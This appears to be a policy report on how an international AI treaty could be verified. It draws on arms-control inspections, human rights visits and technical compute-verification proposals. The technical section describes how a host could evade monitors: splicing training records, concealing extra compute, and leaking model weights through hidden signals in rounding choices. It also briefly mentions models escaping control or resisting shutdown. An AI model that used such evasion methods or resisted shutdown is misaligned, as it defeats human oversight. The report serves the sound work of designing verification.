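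A government that suspects a violation has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It may have to reveal what its spies or satellites have seen in order to name the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state cleaned up in the days before they entered, that state can say that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused state might also demand to inspect one of the accuser's laboratories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments tend not to invoke challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect, as Russia protected Syria.

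The lack of requests is not entirely a sign of failure. Trapp, a former OPCW official, says the organisation resolved many problems through informal questions, technical visits and deadlines set by the Executive Council. In Trapp's account, these methods worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria's war divided the member states. Governments may also comply partly because a challenge inspection is possible, but nobody can measure that effect because no state has ever requested one.

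For AI, governments' reluctance to accuse each other would matter more than the voting rules. Only a few governments have intelligence services that can spot a suspicious training site in another country. Those governments are also likely to have classified AI projects of their own, so they would have the most to lose if the accused country demanded an inspection in return.

### Antarctica and the Soviet germ weapons programme

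The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent, and its inspection rights are unusually broad for an arms control agreement. To check compliance, each of the main parties can appoint observers, who may enter any station at any time without giving a reason and inspect ships and aircraft wherever they unload. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964, during the Cold War.

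The parties could accept open access in Antarctica because none of them kept anything there that it badly wanted to hide. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list the ban on Antarctic military bases among several bans that governments adopted before the banned activity existed, and suggest that it can be easier to give up a weapon that armed forces do not yet rely on. That opportunity is passing for AI, since NNSA already runs a frontier model on a classified network. Open access might still suit a project that governments built together from the start, such as an international laboratory with no national secrets in it.

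The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three official sponsors, yet it then expanded its germ weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

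In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States did not believe them, but it had no right to inspect the site. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

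Inspectors might still have missed some of the Soviet biological weapons programme, because tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, just as AI chips can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. But inspectors with a right of entry could at least have asked why a vaccine plant needed its unusual equipment, and the Soviet government would have had to keep its story consistent at dozens of sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger defence and business secrets.

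### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Baker asks whether an AI treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear treaties. The study covers agreements that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limited American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, Baker finds that the strongest verification system in wide use had "zero known major failures". Weaker, earlier systems did fail, including IAEA safeguards before the Additional Protocol.

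Baker then applies this history to the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, assuming that devices built into the chips would do much of the checking. On that assumption, the main obstacles resemble ones governments have already overcome. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are or let foreigners near secret equipment, but the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were and allowed such access at missile bases. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as the IAEA's, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

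Engineers would first need a secure, affordable way to check chips without revealing what the chips are computing. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand quickly when a crisis makes them willing. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

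Baker's conclusion is more hopeful than the evidence fully supports. "Known" failures exclude undiscovered violations. Detecting a violation also does not always save a treaty. The United States caught Russia testing a banned intermediate-range missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Baker's conclusion also depends on the first preparation, a technical problem that nuclear inspectors never had to solve. The advice to start early with a limited system is better supported, because it rests on what governments have done.

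### The Alva Myrdal Centre study

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 arms control specialists and students for two days to look for lessons for AI governance in its database of verification mechanisms. The database covers 99 mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. One team counted 33 treaties in it and another counted 31, but their main results agree.

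The number of parties largely predicts who does the inspecting:

| | Two-party agreements | Agreements with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| States inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international body inspects | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues also found in *Who Watches?* that international bodies handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on hiding things from them, are in two-party treaties. They recommend including such promises in an AI treaty with many members, which would be new.

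These figures describe what treaties provide for, which can differ greatly from what happens. For example, no member has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's mechanism for challenge inspections. Unsurprisingly, two rivals inspect each other, while a treaty with nearly 200 members relies on hired inspectors.

The two teams draw different lessons. Chennery and colleagues would start with agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and build an international inspectorate later. That order suits private companies but does little about government-owned laboratories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation with its own staff. It would constantly monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

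Because governments are reluctant to accuse one another, the most original proposal would have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. If a site declared as a small research cluster started to draw as much power as a frontier training run, inspectors would go there under a rule that every member had accepted in advance. No government would have to reveal its intelligence or offend an ally.

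Triggering inspections automatically would go further than any existing treaty. The idea of a monitoring network comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose sensors detect nuclear explosions around the world. Even under that treaty, which has never entered into force, a member state must request an inspection and 30 of the 51 members of its council must approve it. Governments that kept the decision to inspect nuclear sites in their own hands may not let a formula make that decision for their AI laboratories. They would also disagree about the threshold, because a low one would send inspectors to harmless sites, while a high one would let a state cheat substantially by staying just below it.

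Andersson Sundén and colleagues also recognise that inspection methods, like limits on chips, would need constant revision, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 mostly still work. They see staffing as another problem, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### A managed-access visit to a classified data centre

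Suppose an AI treaty limits how many AI chips each state may have and copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections. A defence ministry has declared 12,000 chips at a classified data centre, but another government believes there are 30,000 and requests an inspection. The inspectors would check whether the site holds more chips than the ministry declared, but they would have no mandate to find out what the chips are for.

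Before the inspectors enter, the ministry's staff switch off screens, clear desks and cover any labels that name a programme. They put sheets over the storage machines, which may contain model weights, and over network equipment that would show how the system is connected. The inspectors leave their phones and other electronics outside.

The ministry then hands over a list, as Russia did for its missiles. The list shows 250 racks, the tall cabinets that hold computers, with 48 chips in each. The inspectors walk through every hall and count the racks. They choose 25 at random, and the ministry's technicians open those racks and hide everything except the chips. The inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with those on the list.

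The ministry refuses to open one room, which it says contains code equipment. Under managed access, the ministry has to address the suspicion some other way. The inspectors measure the room from outside and find it covers 20 square metres. The alleged 18,000 extra chips would fill 375 racks, which could not fit in that room, so the inspectors can accept the refusal without learning what is inside.

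Inspectors may take away their handwritten notes, the count for each hall, the results of the serial number checks and a list of the places they could not see. They may also take photographs that the ministry's staff took at their request and both sides approved. They may not take storage devices, computer logs, network plans or any part of a model. The treaty organisation would keep the serial numbers and floor plans confidential. New START had the same rule, with an exception if both governments agreed to publish them. The final report would record only whether the count matched the declaration and whether anything had prevented the inspectors from deciding.

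The ministry might try to move the extra chips before the inspectors arrived. At eight chips to a server and about 130 kg per server, 18,000 chips would mean moving 2,250 servers weighing roughly 290 tonnes, or about 15 heavy lorry loads. Under the chemical weapons timetable, the ministry would have 24 hours, including the 12 hours' notice, before it had to start recording vehicles. Disconnecting and loading 94 servers an hour would be difficult, but a ministry that had rehearsed might manage it. An AI treaty should therefore require vehicle records from the moment the host receives notice, and observers could compare them with satellite pictures.

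Managed access would work much less well for a ban on training certain models. The chemical weapons rules allow the host to log off its computers or cover equipment. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the tanks and pipes, where the evidence is, but at a data centre the evidence is in the computers themselves.

### Missiles and training runs

The first agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons had no inspectors. Each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines from space because they were large, took years to build and were easy to recognize. Where two weapons looked too similar, later treaties required governments to make them distinguishable or to open shelter roofs so that satellites could see inside.

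Lamberth and Scharre suggest that an agreement on military AI could regulate features that outsiders can see, such as the size or payload of an autonomous weapon, because software is hard to check. A treaty could apply the same idea to training by allowing large groups of chips only at declared sites. But outsiders could not identify a training run by looking at the building, which looks the same whatever the chips are doing.

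A training run produces a file containing the model. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Satellite imagery can't reveal the file, and an inspector who found it would still have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

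## Human rights treaty bodies and visits to places of detention

Human rights inspectors enter prisons and police cells to find out how officials treat the people inside. Like a dangerous training run, mistreatment can't be detected by counting objects, and governments often want to hide it. Yet almost a hundred states have agreed in advance to let international experts into any place of detention the experts choose. Human rights law also already applies to government AI projects.

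The UN has ten treaty bodies, committees of independent experts that monitor how states carry out human rights treaties. Two of them matter most here. The Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life, privacy and free expression. The Covenant had 175 parties in March 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The Committee against Torture monitors the Convention against Torture, which has 176 parties. Unlike most AI laws, neither treaty has a general exemption for armed forces or intelligence services.

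### Reports, complaints and inquiries

The least intrusive tool is the periodic report. A government describes how it is carrying out the treaty, campaign groups send in their own accounts, and the committee questions the government's delegation in public. It then publishes recommendations, which are not legally binding. The committee does not visit the country, so if it asked how a defence ministry tests its AI, it would depend on the ministry's answers and on whatever outsiders had found.

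Individual complaints go further because the state has to answer a specific accusation. A person who has already tried the national courts can ask the committee to decide whether the state violated the treaty, provided the state has separately accepted this procedure, as 116 states have for the Covenant. In its two sessions up to March 2026, the Human Rights Committee decided 72 complaints on their merits and found violations in 71. These decisions don't bind a state as a court judgment would, and UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) notes that some states have failed to carry out that committee's decisions.

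Article 20 of the Convention against Torture allows the Committee against Torture to open a confidential inquiry when it receives reliable information that officials are practising torture systematically, even if no victim is willing to come forward. The committee invites the state to respond and may then appoint some of its members to investigate. They can visit only if the state agrees. The committee sends its findings to the government and may later publish a summary. Egypt did not agree to a visit during one inquiry, so the committee relied on other evidence and in 2017 published its conclusion that torture there was systematic.

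The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* allows states to opt out of inquiries when they join, and records that China did so.

### Visits under the Optional Protocol

The Convention's Optional Protocol, in force since 2006, is the most intrusive of the four tools. A state that joins it consents to visits in advance. The Protocol had 96 parties in November 2025, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* (2025).

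The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a treaty body of 25 independent experts whom the parties elect, makes the visits. At least two members go on each visit, and they can bring outside specialists, though the host may reject a particular specialist. The government knows that a delegation is coming to the country, but the delegation chooses which places to enter and can arrive at them unannounced.

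The visitors may enter any place where people are, or may be, held on official orders or with officials' consent or acquiescence, including secret prisons whose existence the government denies. They may inspect every part of the building, see all information about the number and treatment of detainees, and talk to detainees without guards present. The Protocol has no equivalent of managed access.

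A government can object only to a visit to a particular place, and only for urgent and compelling reasons of national defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder there. A declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. The reason must temporarily prevent the visit, so national defence can justify a delay but not a permanent exemption.

The Subcommittee sends its report to the government in confidence and publishes it if the government asks. By the end of 2025 it had delivered 95 reports, of which 58 were public, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). If a state refuses to cooperate or to act on the recommendations, the Committee against Torture can publish the report without the state's consent, so governments that want confidentiality have a reason to cooperate.

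Each party must also set up a "national preventive mechanism", a domestic body that visits places of detention regularly between international missions. This body has similar powers of entry, and the state must guarantee its independence and give it the resources it needs. It has the right to contact the Subcommittee directly, which makes it harder for a government to control what the international visitors learn.

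The Protocol protects informants too. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture*, France said when it joined that no French official may punish anyone for giving information to the visitors, unless the informant knew it was false. Engineers at a classified AI laboratory would need similar protection before they could speak freely to an inspector.

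### Which procedures the main states accept

The table shows what six states have accepted. The European Court of Human Rights is a separate regional court whose judgments are binding.

| State | Covenant | Complaints under the Covenant | Convention against Torture | Article 20 inquiries | Complaints about torture | Optional Protocol visits | European Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
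| China | Signed only | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not since 2022 |
| India | Yes | No | Signed only | No | No | No | No |

Of the six states, only France accepts all the procedures. The United States and China accept neither complaints nor visits, although the United States is open to an Article 20 inquiry. Formal acceptance is a poor guide to behaviour, since Russia accepts more of the UN complaint procedures than Britain does.

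The United States has become less cooperative even with mild procedures. Every UN member undergoes a regular review at the Human Rights Council, separate from the treaty bodies, in which other governments question it about its record. In November 2026 the United States became the first country to skip its review entirely, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026). It was the country's second failure to take part, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026). A government that refuses this review is unlikely to volunteer for visits to its weapons laboratories.

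### What already applies to government AI

A state that has joined the Covenant must respect it in its own laboratories, including classified ones. The Human Rights Committee gives the most relevant guidance in General Comment 36 (2018), which interprets the right to life in Article 6. The Committee says that states should consider the right to life when they study or develop new weapons, and should not develop autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them would be lawful. These duties apply before anyone deploys the weapon, which is unusually early for human rights law.

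However, a general-purpose model on a classified network isn't obviously a weapon. The general comment would clearly apply once a ministry adapted the model to select targets. It is much less clear that the comment would apply to a model built for weapons research, even if that model could escape its operators' control.

The committee also says that a state owes duties to people abroad if its activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has long rejected applying the Covenant outside its territory. In the earlier example of the London hospital, the families could in principle complain to the Human Rights Committee if the ministry that ran the model were French or Russian, because both states accept such complaints. State immunity would not block the complaint, but the families would first have to try the French or Russian courts and then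 persuade the committee that the ministry could have foreseen the harm.

Article 17 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. An intelligence agency that trained a model on intercepted messages, or used one to search them, would need a legal basis and would have to keep the interference proportionate. In a declared public emergency, a government can suspend this right, though never the right to life, if the situation strictly requires it.

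The right to free expression can apply to a model's answers. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* cites Pathumma, a language model that a Thai government agency released in early 2025. Thailand bans criticism of the monarchy, in breach of the Covenant, and the article predicts that companies under government pressure will build such restrictions into their AI systems. The Human Rights Committee could ask Thailand about this at the country's next review. Pathumma is far from the frontier, but it shows that human rights bodies can already question a government about a model it built.

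Recent UN work has mostly dealt with how governments use AI. In 2025 the UN's expert group on business and human rights reported on governments and companies that buy and deploy AI, and the UN expert on the independence of judges reported on AI in courts. The Human Rights Committee has not issued a general comment on AI, and the one it was drafting in March 2026 is about freedom of association. None of this gives a state laboratory a standard for testing a frontier model.

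### Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights has reviewed a classified programme without entering the agency that ran it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was collecting internet traffic in bulk. The privacy group Big Brother Watch and others took Britain to the court. They could not prove that GCHQ had read their messages, but the court does not always require such proof when surveillance is secret.

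In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards", meaning controls at every stage from authorisation to later review. It found three flaws in the British system. A government minister approved the warrants, rather than someone independent of the government. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. Analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior approval within the agency.

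The judges reached these findings without examining the intercepted messages. They studied the law, the government's account of its procedures, and the work of two British institutions that could see secret material. The Interception of Communications Commissioner inspected the agencies and published reports, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal could hear classified evidence. The court considered both effective, but they did not make up for the flaws in authorisation.

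In a similar case about a classified AI model, the European Court of Human Rights could examine who approved the use of personal data, whether that person was independent, and whether an inspector could see the records afterwards. The claimants might not have to live in the country concerned. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the court let people living in the United States and Germany complain about British surveillance because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain.

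The right to life might help where privacy law wouldn't, such as when a weapons laboratory trains its model only on physics data. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including public ones, through measures such as licensing and supervision. A court could apply this duty to a government laboratory, but probably only after an accident, when there were victims to bring a case.

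The procedure is also slow. The first *Big Brother Watch* application was filed in 2013, and the final judgment came in 2021, after Britain had replaced the law at issue. A case this slow would be almost useless for stopping a training run that takes a few months, but it could still force a government to improve the permanent system that approves and inspects such runs.

### Overdue reports and cancelled visits

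Many states don't send their reports on time. In May 2026, 25 parties to the Convention against Torture had not submitted an overdue first report, and another 40 were late with a periodic one. Together they make up 37% of the parties. Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020) had already counted 569 overdue reports across the treaty bodies, with fewer than one state in five fully up to date.

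The committees can't keep up even with the reports they receive. The Committee against Torture reviewed eight states in the year to May 2026 and had 52 reports waiting, which would take six and a half years to clear at that pace. At the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), officials said that in 2024 and 2025 the committees had reviewed only one state that had not submitted a report. A government can therefore put off scrutiny for years by not reporting.

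Lack of money has made the delays worse. *UNGA81* (2026), by ISHR, a group that supports human rights defenders, reports that the UN cancelled about 40% of the treaty bodies' scheduled meeting time in 2026. This postponed 51 reviews of states, as well as decisions on more than 100 complaints. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture made only four of the eight visits it had planned for 2025. At four visits a year, it would take 24 years to visit all 96 parties once.

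Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames the two countries that lead in frontier AI, the United States and China, for fueling the UN's financial crisis. If an AI inspectorate relied on the UN's regular budget, the states it most needed to inspect could weaken it by paying late.

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee shows that the method can work on a larger scale. In 2025 it made 22 visits in 20 countries and saw 182 places of detention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe’s Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*. The UN Subcommittee saw just over 100 that year.

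Governments have also blocked visits. The Subcommittee suspended its mission to Azerbaijan in 2014 because officials kept its members out of some places of detention. In 2016 it suspended a visit to Ukraine after officials denied it access to places where it suspected the Security Service was holding people. Ukraine relented, and the Subcommittee finished the visit a few months later. The Subcommittee also suspended visits to Rwanda in 2017 and Australia in 2022, and later cancelled the rest of both.

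The Ukrainian case is the most encouraging for AI oversight because an intelligence service gave way after public criticism. The Australian case shows the risk of divided authority, since two state governments restricted access to places they ran even though the national government had joined the Protocol. An AI treaty would need to require contractors and regional authorities to admit inspectors too.

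### Pairing a domestic inspector with an international visitor

The division of work between the national preventive mechanism and the Subcommittee is the most useful idea to borrow. For a weapons laboratory, the domestic inspector would be a citizen with a security clearance, permanent access to the site and no ties to the project's director. The inspector would read the classified test results, attend some tests and check that the laboratory fixed any problems. A national AI institute might be able to do this job.

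The international visitor would examine the inspector's work more than the model. At each visit, the visitor would ask which systems the inspector had seen, which requests the laboratory had refused and what had happened to earlier recommendations. The visitor could also pick a few past inspections at random and ask to see the records, with secret technical details removed, to make it harder for the inspector to misrepresent its work. The report would stay confidential unless the government refused to cooperate.

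This arrangement addresses a government's most serious objection to inspection, since no foreigner would have to see model weights or weapons data. *Big Brother Watch* offers some evidence that it can work, because the European judges relied on domestic overseers who had access to the secrets. The arrangement would also need fewer visits than torture prevention does. If ten states had frontier projects, four visits a year would reach each of them every two and a half years.

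This arrangement would depend on the domestic inspector's independence. A government could appoint someone loyal or understaff the inspector's office. The Subcommittee complains that many parties to the Protocol are making no effort to set up a national mechanism, and that others have given the task to human rights institutions that already have too much to do. Secrecy laws could also stop an inspector from telling the international visitor about a serious problem. A treaty would have to guarantee a secure channel between the two and protect the inspector from dismissal.

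The international visitors' recommendations would probably not be binding, and publication would be their main sanction. Publicity can embarrass a government over prisoners whose families and lawyers keep asking about them. Publicity would have less effect if the public didn't know what a classified model could do.

The existing treaty bodies couldn't take on this work under their present mandates. The Optional Protocol gives its visitors access to places of detention, which don't include data centres. They could ask how a prison uses AI to decide who goes into solitary confinement, but they couldn't ask a weapons laboratory whether its unreleased model can resist being shut down. Even the duty to protect life doesn't specify which tests a model must pass. A new agreement would have to set those standards and could borrow only the Protocol's rules on entry, confidentiality and domestic inspectors.

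## Checking declared AI data centres without exposing state secrets

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a classified data centre still don't know how the chips have been used, because managed access lets the host log off the computers that hold the evidence. Engineers have proposed using machines to examine the secret records, so that outsiders learn only whether the host has kept the rules. As of December 2026, parts of such a system exist in simulations and on test benches, but no complete system appears to have run at a working data centre.

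According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a host has to prove four claims: it did the work it declared, that work followed the rules, its declared computers did nothing else, and it has no hidden computers. Technical checks could in principle cover the first three. Looking for hidden computers takes other methods, such as intelligence and tips from staff.

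### From a chip count to a yes-or-no answer

Take the earlier example of a defence ministry with 12,000 declared chips at a classified data centre, and suppose it has also agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. A full check would go like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips as they would on a managed-access visit, then seal the racks so that nobody can swap or remove a chip without leaving traces.
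2. Devices on the cables into and out of the cluster, called network taps, copy all the traffic. For each chunk, a tap calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the chunk. Nobody can practically work back from a hash to the data. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the ministry keeps the data.
3. Some time later, the inspectors pick hashes at random.
4. The ministry feeds the matching data into a sealed facility that both sides trust. Computers there confirm that the data still produces the same hashes, repeat the original computation and compare the results.
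5. The facility releases a yes or a no.

The ministry commits to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will pick, just as Russia had to hand over its list of warheads before American inspectors chose a missile.

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints. To check a training run, the facility could repeat part of it by loading one checkpoint, training it on the declared data and seeing whether this produces the next one. To check inference, it could put the same question to the same model. Baker and colleagues suggest checking physics simulations from one saved state to the next, which would be useful at weapons laboratories because they run many simulations.

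A repeat run can give slightly different numbers even when the host is honest, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that the host log whatever fixes this order, such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the arithmetic of one small open-weight model. Cankaya's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American group that believes advanced AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI therefore has a strong interest in showing that governments could verify a treaty, but Cankaya openly states what is missing and asks readers to find mistakes in the paper.

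The sealed facility is the hardest part to agree on. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply, guard and operate the computers, while the host controls the room around them. The host can shield the room against radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information leaves. Three hundred yes-or-no answers carry at most 300 bits, while a one-terabyte file of weights contains about eight trillion. But a single answer can still reveal a secret if the inspectors may ask anything, including whether the training data contains measurements of a particular warhead, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

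### What a random sample can prove

Suppose the ministry has falsified 1% of the segments in its record. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment. The chance that 300 checks catch at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

Cankaya gives the same calculation for other sample sizes:

| Segments checked | Chance of catching the host if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
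|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of false segments and barely on the size of the site. They would need about 300 checks whether the record held a million segments or a billion, so larger data centres need not take more work to verify.

The 95% figure is valid only if the ministry can't predict or influence the draw and every check recognises a false segment. If half the false segments pass the test, the chance of catching one falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. A host could design its records to pass. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with numbers the host prepared earlier and hid in the data. Their suggested defences include making the host start from random weights and shuffle its data in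 an order it did not choose, which makes a prepared result much harder to pass off as real. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

Random checks are also likely to catch cheating only if many segments are false. A cheat could splice together the records of two genuine training runs, leaving only one false segment, where they join. If the record has 100,000 segments, 300 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore need to supplement the compute-intensive repeat runs with a test light enough to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

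Hardware faults and software bugs can also make honest work fail a check. If one honest segment in a thousand fails to reproduce for these reasons, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a deliberate breach, while a host that could blame every mismatch on a bug would have little to fear from inspections. The two governments would have to measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on which extra checks would follow a failure.

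### Work that never reached the record

A sample can't reveal work that the ministry never recorded. Inspectors could try to rule out such work by showing that the recorded work accounts for all of the chips' time, but they would have to know how efficiently the chips ran. Baker and colleagues put that efficiency anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of peak speed, depending on the task and the engineering.

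At the chip speed assumed earlier for Venado, the ministry's 12,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. Suppose the ministry declares exactly that much permitted work, made up of smaller jobs, but its engineers secretly reach 50%. They would finish in October, leaving about ten weeks for another 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming the highest achievable utilisation, but an honest ministry with less skilled engineers could not then account for all its computing time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a ministry become more efficient, though few governments would want to improve a rival's AI programme.

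Sensors could provide another clue because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this using current measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and non-AI work. Some of the training was hidden inside work declared as inference, as a cheating host would try to do. This was a bench test on one chip, so it does not show that the method would work on 12,000 chips in a building that the host controls.

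A different approach is to allow hidden work but stop its results from leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash the traffic, overwrite parts of each message where the host could hide information, and send everything on a fixed schedule so that the host can't signal through timing.

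So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem.

Hidden messages in the model's answers are a more serious weakness. If repeat runs allow for small rounding differences, a host can encode a message by choosing among slightly different answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a host using a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repeat runs would mostly prevent this, which is why the work on rounding matters.

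The gateway also suits a company better than a weapons laboratory. Its designers intended it for a data centre that serves outside customers, but a laboratory's scientists may read the results in the same building. The taps would then have to sit between the chips and the scientists' screens, and guards would have to make sure nobody carried out a storage drive. Even then, a covert model that sent out one sentence a day might be valuable to a ministry, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't reduce such leaks to zero.

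### Assumptions and building times

Baker and colleagues describe three hardware layers for verifying compliance: security features inside the AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power. Each could eventually verify compliance without the others. Three further layers rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues assume that a government, its companies and its chip supplier may all work together to deceive the inspectors.

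Security features built into the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips do. A chip could start only with approved software and then sign a certificate for each job. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the necessary secure enclaves, which shield a computation even from the machine's owner, still need research before governments could rely on them. Such features have a poor track record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

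Taps and sensors avoid that drawback. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya points out that engineers could fit taps at several levels of any existing data centre's network. Taps closer to the chips give a better view but have to handle more data. One tap between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to sample or process the traffic as it passed. Baker and colleagues also regard proving from the captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program as an unsolved problem.

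In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose combining simple, purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: training may be spread over many small sites, methods may improve quickly, armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. This makes their conclusion more relevant to government projects than one that assumes cooperative companies.

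Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also assume a well-resourced government trying to cheat. They find that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, no existing chip can report its location securely enough to satisfy a rival state, but an inspector can visit and leave a camera behind. Inspectors who briefly see the code could learn which power patterns match which jobs, and then rely on outside measurements. Both substitutions require the host to trust more foreigners with more of its secrets, so they would work better at a research ministry's data centre than at a weapons laboratory.

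The estimates of how long the parts would take to build vary widely:

| What states would build | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips, with cameras left on site | Could begin almost at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| A demonstration version of the gateway | A small team for a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| A tamper-proof monitoring processor attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
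| Purpose-built verification hardware and a mutually checked data centre | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| AI chips with much stronger security features | No date given | Baker and colleagues |

These figures cover only engineering time, and they assume that the work is funded and that governments want it done. They leave out the time a security service would take to approve foreign equipment in a secret building, which could easily be longer. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing that repeat runs require "a tall order" and expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. Baker and colleagues think hosts could probably get round the technical layers until that research makes substantial progress.

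### When the host is a government

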